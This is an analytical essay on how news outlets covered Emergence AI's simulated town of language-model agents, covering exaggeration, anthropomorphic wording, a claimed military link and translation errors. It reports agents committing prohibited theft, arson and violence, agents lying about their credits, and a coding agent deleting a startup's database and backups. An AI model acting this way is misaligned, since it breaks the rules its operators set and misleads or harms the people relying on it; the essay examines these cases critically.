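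Loose talk of motives can also lead to wrong explanations. In September, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributed to the researchers the view that models were inclined to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok world doesn't fit this explanation, because its agents were punching one another before they'd had weeks to develop personalities. Akkil and colleagues report that violence began there within hours, and that five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

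The agents did have rules, though, and broke them. Euronews (2026) reported that agents in every world had the same prohibitions on theft, arson, violence, deception and hoarding. The actual prompts mixed these bans with incentives, but the description agents saw for the arson tool used the word "criminal". A reporter who writes "crime" is therefore using the designers' own term. A more technical phrase, such as "executed the arson function", would also be accurate, but it would leave out the most important fact about the function, that the agents' instructions prohibited it.

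This defence works well for "crime" and "arson". It also works for Malwarebytes' opening claim that the agents "were told not to commit crimes". It doesn't work for the next claim, that they "mostly committed crimes anyway", because even Gemini's agents broke rules in only about one action in 20, and Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own world.

The defence is much weaker for love and remorse, since no rule or log entry establishes either. Malwarebytes was clearly joking when it credited GPT-5-mini's agents with "admirable restraint" for committing so few crimes, as they were failing to do much at all, but the joke shows how easily a motive can fit a number and still be wrong. No record could confirm or refute "unhinged", because the word doesn't describe anything in particular that the agents did.

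### Exaggeration between the laboratory and the headline

Researchers have studied, mostly in health science, how claims become stronger as they are reported to the public. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) cites several studies in which press releases tended to sensationalise the papers they announced, and presents software that detects this by comparing the strength of causal claims in the press release and the paper.

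*Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases* uses a scale for the same purpose. Its researchers searched a press-release service in February 2026 for chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease, and compared 61 releases with the abstracts of the papers behind them. They gave a term no points for reporting only an association, one for making a conditional causal claim and two for stating a cause outright. The scorers knew which texts were releases and which were abstracts, so their expectations could have influenced the scores.

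Emergence AI's post would probably get a mixed score on such a scale. The company writes that a safe agent "can" learn unsafe norms, but claims without qualification that agent societies "hit critical 'tipping points'". It then denies making causal claims about the models.

News about space research shows a similar pattern. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* compared scientific papers with the press releases and news articles about them. The papers contained by far the least speculation and promise. In five of the categories studied, under 6% of papers contained any. The researchers were not surprised, because journals limit speculation and scientists risk their reputations if they overreach.

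The technical paper, whose title page is dated May 2026, has a limitations section that warns against treating the results as model rankings. Emergence AI's post of 14 May does not mention the paper, so a journalist working from the post alone would not have seen the warning.

*Press release guide for genomic research and medicine*, written with members of the public in Japan, sums up earlier research in which the quality of newspaper stories tended to match the quality of the press releases behind them. Some of those studies identified missing caveats as one cause of inaccurate news. The Emergence post included caveats about the single representative run and about causation, but the early retellings dropped them. The company could have made that less likely by putting the caveats near the top or repeating them in its statements to the press, though outlets that link to a post can also be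 expected to read it to the end.

### What readers take away

A headline matters more if people remember it better than the article. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments on false headlines and corrections. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), younger and older adults read headlines and later tried to recall the true details. They did much better when a true headline had appeared twice than when it had corrected a false one. Some of that advantage comes from repetition, and differences in earlier exposure to the false version did not significantly affect recall of the true one.

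Corrections seem to work better when they remind people of the error. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which some corrections came with a reminder of the false headline. Participants who saw the reminder recalled more true details and better remembered that a correction had taken place.

Unilad Tech's case is different because "disturbing" is an opinion and can't be false in the way these headlines were. The experiments also didn't test a headline against the article beneath it. But if the findings apply here, a calm article will do little to change the impression left by an alarming headline unless it addresses the headline directly. Unilad Tech's article apparently doesn't address the mismatch.

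Human-like descriptions of AI are common well beyond tabloids. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) examined a year of news articles and of research abstracts from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic body for language technology. It found such descriptions in 88% of the news articles and 74% of the abstracts. Journalists often take this language from scientists, as they did with Emergence AI.

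*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* uses a stricter definition and reports less dramatic results. It examines 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024 for language that attributes human-like thought to AI. Such language was present but not dominant, and it varied more between outlets than between regions. The two results are compatible because an article can contain one phrase that humanizes AI without treating AI as a mind throughout.

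The best evidence on whether this language changes opinions comes from an experiment that ran from January to May 2026. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 815 responses from English speakers in the United States. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these readers got a version with human-like wording, and the rest got one without it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

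The wording made almost no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, which are the closer match to Emergence World, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven measures. It was inconclusive on five and weakly favoured an effect on one.

A separate group of 97 people, who read articles that openly warned of catastrophe, did become more negative about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. The group also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. That result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of the shift. They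 asked the same question about society both times.

Hou and colleagues' experiment covered only a single session, and they point out that small effects could build up over years of exposure. Their human-like texts were also mild explainers that did not describe programs falling in love or burning down a pier. "Unhinged" and "disturbing" are closer to the language of the openly alarming articles, since both words directly signal how worried readers should be.

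If the finding holds for stories like this one, replacing "Mira decided" with "the model generated" would do little to reassure someone who has just read about 683 crimes. Explaining that the prompt rewarded punching, or that another town had no crimes, would probably be more reassuring.

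## The link to drones and weapons

Early coverage linked the virtual arson to real-world danger. Modernity, citing "a report from Channel 4", said that the experiment was a simulation but that the same AI models were "already flying drones, running infrastructure and being built into weapons systems". ZeroHedge repeated the sentence when it reposted the article. The 683 crimes in the Gemini world matter much more if this claim is true and the models behave on a battlefield as they did in the town.

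### Who gave the warning

Channel 4's exact words are uncertain, because the embedded copies of its post on X break off before any mention of drones. The claim could come from the rest of the post or from a broadcast. Modernity paraphrased it without quotation marks, so the word "same", on which the argument depends, may be Modernity's own. Emergence AI didn't mention drones or weapons in its May post, but part of the idea could have come from Nitta's remark to the press about "humanoid robots, drones and vehicles".

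Improve the News' *AI Agents Commit Arson, Crimes in Virtual World Test* (2026) includes a more specific warning. It presents two competing readings of the story, and in the more critical one, an unnamed CEO warns that agents could "go rogue" in military contexts and kill innocent people. Creatori di Futuro's *Gli agenti IA lasciati liberi tendono all'anarchia*, an Italian retelling, attributes what sounds like the same concern to David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College London. Shrier reportedly feared that an agent might interpret its mission too broadly and overstep its limits, with terrible consequences for civilians.

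Shrier is the likelier source, because the Italian article names him and reports separate comments from him, Nitta and Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh. It also links to the Guardian's article, where those comments probably first appeared. "One CEO" may also mean Shrier, since a professor can run a company. But Creatori di Futuro isn't fully reliable. It wrongly places Mira and Flora in the Gemini-only simulation, and it credits Shrier with proposing strict mathematical rules in place of verbal instructions, which is Emergence AI's own position. The writer may have confused Shrier's remarks with Nitta's, in which case the warning came from the head of a company that sells the remedy.

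### How the claim hardened

Modernity's version had two safeguards: it credited Channel 4 and reminded readers that the town was a simulation. Later versions were bolder.

| Outlet | What it wrote | Source it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Modernity | The same models are "already flying drones" and "being built into weapons systems" | Channel 4 |
| News Anarchist | The town was "a stress test of systems already in operational use" | Channel 4, for the military use |
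| Improve the News | AI is "already running real-world infrastructure and being built into modern weapons systems" | None |
| ThePrint | AI models control drones autonomously and "lock targets in real time on the battlefield" | None |

News Anarchist wrote that Channel 4 had "documented" the military use, a stronger word than Modernity's "notes". It also wrote that the town was designed to mirror the conditions these systems would face in operation. On the same page, a columnist called Jordan Calloway dismissed the story as "pure hype" and credited the experiment to researchers at Princeton, although the six people who wrote the technical paper all work at Emergence AI. The site discloses that it uses AI to help write its articles, which may explain why the page contains both views.

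ThePrint changed the claim in a different way, describing the models as picking out targets on their own. Modernity had described them as built into weapons, which could mean many things, including software that sorts reports.

The link also affected how the OECD's monitor classified the experiment. Its machine-written explanation calls the simulation an "AI Incident" because of the harm inside the virtual world and the plausible harm from real-world uses of such agents, "especially military applications". The monitor has a separate category, hazards, for events that could lead to harm, so the second reason doesn't show that an incident has taken place.

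A similar story had spread three years earlier. A software developer's blog (Willison, 2023) quoted a conference summary in which a simulated drone was tasked with destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving final approval. The drone supposedly attacked its operator because the operator kept refusing permission. An update then explained that the scenario was a "thought experiment". Emergence World is better evidence because its agents did run and the company has published logs, but its agents had no drones.

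The war in Iran probably made the connection feel natural in 2026. Six weeks before the first retellings, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) described growing public unease about American and Israeli use of AI in the war. People were asking what part algorithmic targeting played and who was responsible when civilians died.

Even so, only a minority of the coverage seems to have made the military link. None of the headlines on Emergence AI's press list mentions drones, weapons or war. Fortune (2026) tied the results to businesses that use agents without proper guardrails, and Malwarebytes tied them to agents that run financial systems, file taxes and buy groceries. The cryptocurrency site ForkLog presented the agents as criminals, and Verdict's interviewer, Mishra, named finance, telecoms and the car industry as the sectors that needed stronger guardrails.

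### Are the same models in military use?

"The same AI models" could mean the exact versions used in the town (such as Gemini 3 Flash), their model families (such as Gemini), or AI in general. The claim becomes easier to support as the meaning gets broader.

AI in general is clearly linked to weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes modern weapons that use AI models first developed for civilian purposes, and calls for separate rules for these weapons. The dangers it identifies include misclassifying targets in unfamiliar conditions and escalating a conflict through unpredictable outputs.

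Among the model families, the best evidence concerns Claude. In *Anthropic vs Pentagono*, Ciacci (2026) reported that Claude processed data and summarised intelligence documents on the night of 1 March, during American attacks on Iranian targets. Citing CBS News and the Wall Street Journal, Ciacci added that Claude had actively contributed to the operations. Later that month, in a commentary for Fortune (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger wrote that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow its AI in lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic was presumably still refusing, since the Pentagon would not need to press for something it already had.

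The other three companies also had military ties. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop workflows that use AI agents. An essay published by the Brazilian institute IHU (2025) cites a February 2025 Associated Press investigation, which found that the Israeli army was increasingly using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI had also announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones. This defensive work was about as close as any of the four families had publicly come to drone warfare.

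Much of this work is planning. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project involving Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, whose stated purpose is to provide AI-assisted planning, decision support and automated workflows. A model in such a system might write a plan that sends drones somewhere, but most readers will picture something else when they read that it is "flying drones".

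However, AI agents can direct armed drones. TechSpot reported on a test in California by the startup Scout AI. After someone entered a command phrase, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) planned the mission and delegated parts of it to smaller models, of around 10 billion parameters, on a ground vehicle and on drones. These models sent commands to the driving and flight-control software, and the system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. The test shows that the technique works, but not that any army is using Claude, Gemini, Grok or GPT in this way.

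Other stories about drones describe different uses of AI. Red Hot Cyber's *A step toward autonomous warfare* describes a project in which generative AI wrote the control software for a small drone. The drone ran that code on an onboard computer, while conventional firmware handled the low-level control. In August, *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Ukrainian commanders had described Russian drones piloted by an experimental AI system. That report makes fully autonomous drones a more immediate concern than they were in May, but it isn't evidence about the four models in the town.

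Very little evidence supports the claim if it refers to the exact versions in the experiment. GPT-5-mini didn't exist when the Associated Press published its findings, and the reports about Iran refer to Claude without identifying Sonnet 4.6. Akkil and colleagues chose their versions to keep a two-week simulation affordable, and the Grok version answers without first reasoning step by step. An army could well be using one of the four versions for some office task, but nothing suggests that armed forces chose the same versions for weapons.

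The claim that the models are "running infrastructure" is too vague to test, because "infrastructure" can mean power grids or a company's web servers. Akkil and colleagues list "infrastructure-management agents" among real uses of autonomous AI but don't say what those agents manage. News Anarchist took the word to mean power grids.

### The war in Iran

The most serious real case is the war in Iran. According to an account on Ubiratã Online, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets there and used AI tools to summarise intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike plans. The account presents agents that act on their own as the next step.

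Together with Ciacci's report about Claude, this supports an important part of what Modernity attributed to Channel 4. A model family used in the town apparently helped with the work behind a bombing campaign. The tasks Ciacci names are processing data and summarising documents, which are very different from flying a drone.

The use of Claude in Iran does not, in itself, support the comparison with the town either. In the town, agents broke a rule they had read. A tool that summarises intelligence can contribute to a terrible mistake while following every instruction, for example by passing on an outdated report that its users then trust.

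### Would the agents' conduct carry over?

An agent in Emergence World could call a function that set a building on fire, and the software carried it out at once. A military planning system like Thunderforge produces plans and recommendations for its users. Scout AI's system is closer to the town in this respect, because its models sent commands directly to machines.

The agents' goals were also unusual. According to Emergence AI, the town as a whole had no goal. Each agent had a role and had to earn the energy that kept it alive. The agents' prompt included an "ultimate goal" to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment", and an instruction not to simply follow others. An officer is very unlikely to give a targeting system such instructions. A military agent also wouldn't normally have to compete for the electricity it runs on, so it would lack one of the main reasons the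 town's agents had to steal.

The length of operation matters because Emergence AI's central argument is about drift over days and weeks. Scout AI's vehicle was moving within minutes of the order, which leaves little time for drift. But the Grok agents started punching each other within hours, so trouble doesn't always require a long run.

Software that guards military computer networks probably resembles the town more closely than a drone does, because it may have to run continuously and adapt to opponents. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) summarises a warning by the researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that such software, if free to find creative defences, might learn to imitate protected symbols such as the Red Cross emblem, because an attacker who sees the emblem may call off the attack. This would violate the laws of war even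 though no one had ordered it. It is a possible future failure, but it depends on the kind of freedom that the town's agents had.

Another important difference is that no human approved the agents' actions in the town, whereas an army can require a person to approve every strike. That requirement would stop an agent from starting a fire on its own initiative, but it is less reassuring if the same agent also decides what that person sees. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* compares the problem to a police officer who effectively decides a case by showing a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaving out a video that supports the suspect's alibi, even though the prosecutor acts in good faith.

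If this is the main danger, the crime count is the wrong figure to take from the experiment, because an agent that misinforms the people who rely on it would be more relevant than one that burns down a pier. In the Claude world, which had no crimes, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begging for credits lied by claiming to have fewer than it had. None of the outlets that made the military link mentioned these cases, and Modernity couldn't have learned of them from the company's blog post, which omits them. The finding is still weak evidence about targeting, because the agents were lying to other characters to stay alive. A test of military relevance would have to check whether a model misleads its own operator.

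### Instructions and enforced limits

The strongest defence of the link concerns the limits of instructions in general, so the town doesn't need to resemble a battlefield. Akkil and colleagues argue that an instruction is only a "soft constraint", because the model has learned to follow instructions but nothing physically stops it from doing otherwise. They cite a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model has any chance of producing some behavior, a suitable prompt of limited length can bring it out. They also cite 2025 work by Ball and colleagues, which shows that no efficient filter can catch all such prompts, given standard assumptions in cryptography.

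These results matter more in war than in most settings because an enemy has every reason to look for the prompt that works. Scale matters too, because most tests would miss a model breaking a rule once in 10,000 actions, but a fleet of agents taking 10,000 actions a day would break it about once a day. That rate would be acceptable for spelling errors but not for attacks on civilians.

The kind of software check that Akkil and colleagues recommend could prevent a weapon from firing without an officer's signed authorisation, whatever the model wrote. This is a sound argument against relying on a prompt to control a weapon, and it applies to any of the four models.

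It also makes the experiment less important to the conclusion. The proofs would hold without the experiment, which adds an example of models breaking written rules under a prompt that rewarded one of the prohibited acts. The experiment also includes a counterexample, the crime-free Claude world. That world doesn't prove that instructions are safe, but outlets that cited the experiment as evidence that AI ignores its rules should have addressed it.

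Enforced limits can fail in war when they rely on outdated information. A formally verified system can check a target against a list of protected sites, but if a school opened after the list was compiled, the system could still approve a strike on it. The remedy that Emergence AI recommends would help against an agent that exceeds its orders, but much less against a mistaken order.

### No military system in the test

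The most serious objection to the link is that Emergence AI tested no military system. Its agents had no weapons or commanders, and nobody asked them to identify a target or refuse an unlawful order. A model that treated the town as fiction could still handle a real targeting task with care, and a model that behaved well in the town could fail at that task. Claude's clean record and Gemini's crimes are therefore equally weak evidence of how each model would behave in military use.

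The company's accounts of its purpose support this objection. Nitta told the French business site Journal du Net in July that the company studies autonomous systems mainly for business settings (*Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)*, 2026). He said it had created Emergence World to find out whether systems based only on language models could pursue goals for a long time while following the rules. Ravi Kokku, another co-founder, described a similar aim to the Indian science magazine Shaastra, asking how anyone would know six months from now whether "the agents we employ" were drifting from their goals.

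Still, a general weakness in following rules could appear in more than one setting, and a military buyer would be wise to look for it. Emergence World could help with part of this. According to Akkil and colleagues, the platform can simulate a malicious agent, phishing attacks and instructions hidden in what an agent reads, all of which an enemy might try. A useful test would give the models a planning task, a list of protected sites and a human supervisor, then measure how often they proposed a prohibited target or withheld information the supervisor needed. The researchers could run it with and without an enforced check, and with the model versions that armed forces use.

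## Coverage in Russian

Emergence AI's press list has articles in ten languages, including Danish and Greek, but none in Russian. A few searches in Russian turn up two articles from outlets in Russia. Naina Kurbanova's *Алгоритмы власти* (2026), or "Algorithms of power", appeared in the newspaper Izvestia on 12 June, and Boris Satarov's *Огонь, кражи и насилие* (2026), or "Fire, theft and violence", appeared on the website of the television station Channel Five on 21 September. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency site that publishes in Russian and English, ran *AI Agents Resort to Arson and Crime in Virtual World* (2026) in its English edition on 18 May.

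The searches found no May report from a newspaper, news agency, technology site or broadcaster in Russia, but they were too few to show that none exists. Three reports are also too few to support a conclusion about Russian media, especially as the two from Russia aren't independent of each other. Izvestia's website lists Channel Five and National Media Group among its partner sites, Channel Five has a news programme called Izvestia, and Satarov's article uses an Izvestia photograph.

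ForkLog belongs in a separate group because nothing in its report places it in Russia. Its publishing system uses UTC+3, which in May is the local time in both Kyiv and Moscow.

### ForkLog's crime story

ForkLog published its report four days after the company's post and framed the experiment as a crime story. The opening sentence lists violence, arson and self-destruction, and the results appear under the subheading "Criminals". The report names all four models but not the companies that make them, and it doesn't mention drones or weapons.

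ForkLog also reports that agents committed crimes without mentioning that the designers had prohibited those acts and had supplied the tools for them. It doesn't give the number of towns, and it refers to "mixed environments" in the plural, although only one of the five towns had a mix of models. It includes neither of the company's disclaimers.

ForkLog's only linked source for the experiment is the company's post, which it calls a study. ForkLog must have had another source, because it reports that Mira and Flora became romantic partners, grew disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to buildings, and the post doesn't describe the two as a couple. That source could be the Guardian or Decrypt. Decrypt, like ForkLog, covers cryptocurrency, and their headlines are very similar, though ForkLog's lacks the words "Digital" and "Study".

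ForkLog writes that GPT-5-mini's agents committed no crimes, but Emergence AI counted two. It also reports that Grok's agents turned violent within four days, but omits that all ten died.

ForkLog's article ends with an April incident in which the coding assistant Cursor, running on the model Opus 4.6, deleted the startup PocketOS's main database and all its backups in nine seconds. This is more relevant than most of what Modernity added to its version, because an AI agent damaged a real business. But it illustrates Emergence AI's argument poorly, because the company was worried about agents that drift over days and weeks.

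ForkLog doesn't connect this example to the town, although Opus 4.6 is a Claude model from Anthropic. A few lines earlier, it had reported that Claude's agents broke no laws in a world populated only by them. The two reports don't contradict each other, because Claude's agents in the town ran on a different version, Sonnet 4.6. But a reader who knew that both were Claude models would be less inclined to treat the clean record in the town as a guarantee of good behavior elsewhere.

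### What happened to Mira's diary

Emergence AI quoted Mira's diary as calling the vote for its own deletion "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". ForkLog's English report gives the line as "the only remaining act of autonomy preserving integrity". The quotation was most likely translated into Russian and back into English, since a report written in English would have no reason to reword it. The English page also still has requests in Russian for readers to subscribe and to report mistakes in the text, which supports this explanation.

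The Russian wording can only be guessed, but translation could plausibly explain both changes. Russian has no everyday equivalent of "agency" in the sense of a capacity to act, so a translator could reasonably have chosen a word meaning autonomy or independence. "Coherence" could have become *tselostnost*, which means wholeness. That word is also the standard Russian for "integrity" in phrases such as "territorial integrity" and "data integrity", so someone translating it back might choose "integrity".

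Both changes affect the meaning. Agency is the ability to act at all, while autonomy usually means freedom from control by others. "Autonomy" makes Mira sound like a rebel, which suits a story about an agent that had burned down the town hall. But the word doesn't fit the removal well, because other agents also had to vote for it.

The second change matters more because "integrity", unlike "coherence", can mean honesty or moral principle, and an English reader may well take it that way when it refers to a character. Mira then seems to have died for its principles. *Tselostnost* doesn't normally carry that moral sense, so if this was the Russian word, the translation back into English would have misled readers of the English edition but not Russian readers. The result resembles the guilt and remorse that other outlets attributed to Mira, but two ordinary choices by a translator would have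 been enough to produce it, without anyone inventing a feeling.

The rest of the sentence changed as well. The company wrote that Mira cast "the decisive vote for her own removal", but ForkLog wrote "the deciding vote for her own elimination". "Deciding" is harmless, but "elimination" sounds more like a killing. ForkLog puts the whole sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to "Emergence AI experts", so readers will assume these are the company's words.

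ForkLog also quotes the claim that safety is not "a static property of a neural network". The wording may be another trace of Russian, since Russian-language journalists often write *neiroset*, "neural network", where English-speaking ones would write "model" or "chatbot". Izvestia, for instance, lists the plural among the keywords for Kurbanova's article. The change does little harm here, because the language models in the town are neural networks.

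These errors are small compared with Modernity's hallucinated rule, and ForkLog's readers would still have understood that Mira voted for its own deletion. They matter mainly to anyone quoting the diary. Any interpretation of what Mira "meant" depends on the few published words, and ForkLog's version replaces the two most important ones.

### Izvestia and the question of power

The full headline of Kurbanova's article translates as "Algorithms of power: can AI control society". Izvestia ran it in its science and technology section, with separate summaries for search engines and shared links.

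The search summary is fairly accurate. It reports that Emergence AI's experiment showed differences in the behaviour of virtual communities *pod upravleniem* different language models. The phrase can mean "governed by", but Russian speakers also use it for a computer running a particular operating system. Similarly, a town "run by" Claude in English could be one that Claude governs or one whose characters use Claude as their software. The software meaning applies to all five worlds, and the governing meaning is partly true as well because the agents voted on proposals and amended their constitution.

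The summary for shared links goes much further, stating that the experiment showed an expansion of AI's role in making decisions for humans. The experiment did not show this, because no human lived in the town and the agents made decisions only for one another. An experiment on AI's role in human decisions would need human participants and would probably test whether they accepted or overruled the system's advice.

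Other outlets besides Izvestia also focused on power. Emergence AI's press list includes a German report headlined "How different AI models would rule the world" and a BBC News Brasil article about what happens when AI agents administer a virtual city. Gizmodo described the models as "in charge" of a society. Such headlines are less lurid than those about arson, but they can also mislead, by presenting a test of how agents treat one another as a trial run for governing people.

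Izvestia receives financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, according to its website, but it doesn't use the experiment against American AI companies in the headline or the summaries. It doesn't mention drones or weapons there either.

### Channel Five in September

Satarov's article appeared four months after ForkLog's. Its full headline translates as "Fire, theft and violence: why AI agents began breaking prohibitions in order to survive". He credits Live Science, an American science news site, for the story and Emergence AI's report for the figures. The table compares his article with ForkLog's.

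| | ForkLog, 18 May | Satarov, 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source named | Emergence AI's post | Live Science and Emergence AI's report |
| Number of worlds | Not given | Five, with ten agents each |
| Ban on crimes | Not mentioned | Mentioned, along with the tools for committing them |
| Claude world | No crimes | No crimes, all ten agents still running |
| Gemini world | 683 incidents | 683 violations |
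| Grok world | Violence within four days | No result given |
| GPT-5-mini world | No crimes, all agents dead | Two violations, all agents gone within seven days |
| Mira and Flora | Romantic partners, world not specified | Arsonists in the mixed world, no romance |
| Caution about the results | None | Unnamed experts warn against treating them as a forecast |

Satarov's account is the better of the two on almost every point. He explains the experiment's basic design, in which the roles and rules were the same in every world and only the models differed. He also correctly places Mira and Flora in the mixed world, a detail several earlier writers got wrong. He had the advantage of writing in September, when the technical paper and months of other coverage were available.

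The obvious omission in the two Russian reports is the fate of Grok's world. Satarov lists Grok among the models tested but doesn't say how its world ended, while ForkLog mentions the violence but not the deaths. This was one of the most popular parts of the story elsewhere, and ten headlines on Emergence AI's press list describe Grok's world as collapsing, dying out or being destroyed. With only two reports, the omission could easily be a coincidence.

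Like ForkLog, Satarov doesn't name the companies behind the models, so his article can hardly serve as a warning about them. He doesn't mention drones or weapons either, although the latest news list on the same Channel Five page that morning included a report that Russian air defences had destroyed 244 Ukrainian drones overnight.

Satarov's vocabulary is in some ways more careful than the company's. The subheading refers to 683 *uslovnye* crimes, meaning crimes only by convention. English-language reporters needed a word such as "virtual" or "simulated" to make the same point, and many left it out. Satarov also writes that GPT-5-mini's agents "ceased to exist", while the company described them as "perishing". But a second heading on the page calls the 683 crimes "violations of the law", without the qualifying word.

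Satarov's translation makes one of the rules stricter than it was. The company's list of prohibited acts included hoarding resources, which Satarov translates as *nakoplenie*, a word that means accumulation and is related to the ordinary Russian word for savings. A ban on accumulation would seem to forbid agents from saving at all, rather than just from keeping too much. Since agents had to spend credits to recharge, a literal ban would have made the town almost unlivable.

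The article ends with the experts cautioning that such environments can help find possible failures, but that conclusions require repeatable experiments and an explanation of each change in behaviour. This is similar to the company's own two disclaimers, though Satarov doesn't mention that the figures come from a single run of each world.

### Did the agents break the rules to survive?

The phrase "in order to survive" comes from Live Science, whose headline described agents resorting to "crime and self-destruction to survive" and asked whether they would do the same in the real world. Satarov kept survival as the motive, left out the self-destruction, and moved the question about the real world to his last paragraph.

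The Russian headline implies a motive a little more strongly. Russian has two common words for "why", *pochemu* for causes and *zachem* for purposes. Satarov's headline uses *zachem*, which presents the agents as breaking the rules for a purpose. He is more cautious in his opening sentence, writing only that the agents stole, fought and set fires in a world where they had to earn energy to go on existing.

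This explanation has some merit, since agents needed credits to stay alive and could steal them. Satarov also mentions that agents could obtain energy legally through programming, research, data analysis and construction. This is slightly oversimplified, because new credits depended on other agents' votes, not on the work itself.

But most of the crimes were not directly connected to survival. A punch restored an agent's Influence, not its energy, and burning down a building earned nothing. Thefts made up only about 10% of the crimes in both the Gemini world and the mixed world, according to the breakdowns in Verdict and in Akkil and colleagues' paper. Violence might have helped some agents indirectly, for example by frightening a neighbour into handing over credits, but arson could also have made survival harder for everyone by closing the homes where agents recharged.

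Crime did not keep agents alive either. All agents survived in both the Gemini world, which had the most crimes, and the Claude world, which had none, while Grok's agents were violent and all died. Satarov's article includes part of this comparison, reporting Gemini's 683 violations, Claude's clean record, and the survival of all of Claude's agents.

"In order to survive" is therefore a reasonable description of some of the thefts, though the published figures don't show how many thieves were short of credits. The incentives the designers wrote into the prompt are a more plausible explanation than survival for the fire and violence in Satarov's headline.

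## Fortune and the ranking of AI models

In the first two weeks, most headlines were about what AI agents do when nobody supervises them. On 28 May, the American business magazine Fortune presented the experiment as a contest between companies' products. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported the same five towns and the same crime figures as earlier writers, but the headline presented Claude as the winner and Grok, which "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days", as the loser.

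In Entman's terms, this changed both the problem and the remedy. If agents in general misbehave, the problem is their autonomy and the remedy is supervision or enforced limits, whereas if only some models do, the problem is a bad product and the remedy is to buy a better one. Emergence AI had argued for enforced limits, and the first of its five conclusions was that safety is not a property of a model.

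### What Fortune reported

Angelo took everything about the experiment, including all the quotations, from the company's post and cited no outside researcher. Most of the facts are right. The article explains that every town had ten agents under the same prohibitions. It also gives Gemini's 683 crimes, so anyone who read past the headline could see that Grok's total was not the highest.

Angelo added the business context. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows, was already deploying what it calls an "Autonomous Workforce", AI specialists that complete whole business processes without human intervention. In a global survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only 21% of companies reported having mature governance for the risks of AI agents. Business agents are a more natural comparison than drones, because Emergence AI builds agents for businesses. But neither ServiceNow's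 deployment nor the survey is evidence that an office agent would behave like a resident of the town.

Angelo also overstated the Deloitte figure by writing that most enterprises scaling up the technology do so "absent proper guardrails". A company that wouldn't call its governance mature may still have guardrails, such as a spending limit that an agent cannot exceed.

The most serious omission concerns the mixed world. Angelo mentioned it only as the place with the most disagreement and debate, leaving out its 352 crimes, its seven deaths, and that Claude's agents committed crimes there. Emergence AI had mentioned the crimes by Claude's agents in the same paragraph as the crime totals. This result qualifies the headline most directly, because it suggests that "Claude was the safest" may hold only when all the neighbours are Claude too. The evidence for this later turned out to be thin, but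 nobody could have known that from the May post.

### 332 votes

Angelo wrote that the Claude world had "332 votes cast in favor of 58 proposals for a 98% approval rate". In the company's post, 332 is the total number of votes, not the number in favour, so about 325 votes were in favour and about seven were not.

Angelo's interpretation of the figure matters far more than the seven votes. Angelo used it to illustrate stability and left out the company's own criticism of a "rubber-stamp dynamic", although the article does mention Claude's "rare dissent" and describes the Gemini and Grok worlds as more deliberative.

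Gizmodo kept the criticism but misread the number differently, reporting that Claude's world passed 98% of its 58 proposals. The 98% is the share of individual votes in favour, not the share of proposals that passed. Under the 70% rule, passing 57 proposals in a full town would have taken at least six votes each besides the proposer's, or 342 in all, but only about 325 were available.

If the software applied that rule as written, some of Claude's proposals must have failed because too few agents voted, even though almost nobody voted against them. Proposals received fewer than six votes on average. However, Akkil and colleagues also say the vote takes place among the agents present at the town hall. If only those agents counted towards the 70%, Gizmodo's figure is possible.

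Coverage of the other worlds contained the same misreading. Gizmodo reported that Grok's agents passed 80% of their ten proposals, and IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* repeated this, crediting Gizmodo. Gizmodo had also counted two proposals in GPT-5-mini's world, and Riethmüller's *Research simulation*, on the German technology site heise, described them as two enacted laws. Akkil and colleagues later reported that GPT-5-mini's agents never cast a vote.

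The mixed world had the most civic participation overall, according to the June paper, and Gizmodo reported that it had 59 proposals to Claude's 58. Emergence AI mistakenly said in its post that Claude had the highest participation, and Angelo repeated the mistake.

### Governors and residents

In the Grok world, Grok was the software behind all ten residents, and no model ruled over any of the towns. Yet Angelo described each simulation as "governed by a different AI", and a photo caption in the article uses the phrase "controlled by a different model".

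A ruler whose population dies has failed the people in its care, or killed them. The extinction in Emergence World was different because the ten agents that died were also the ones that carried out the attacks.

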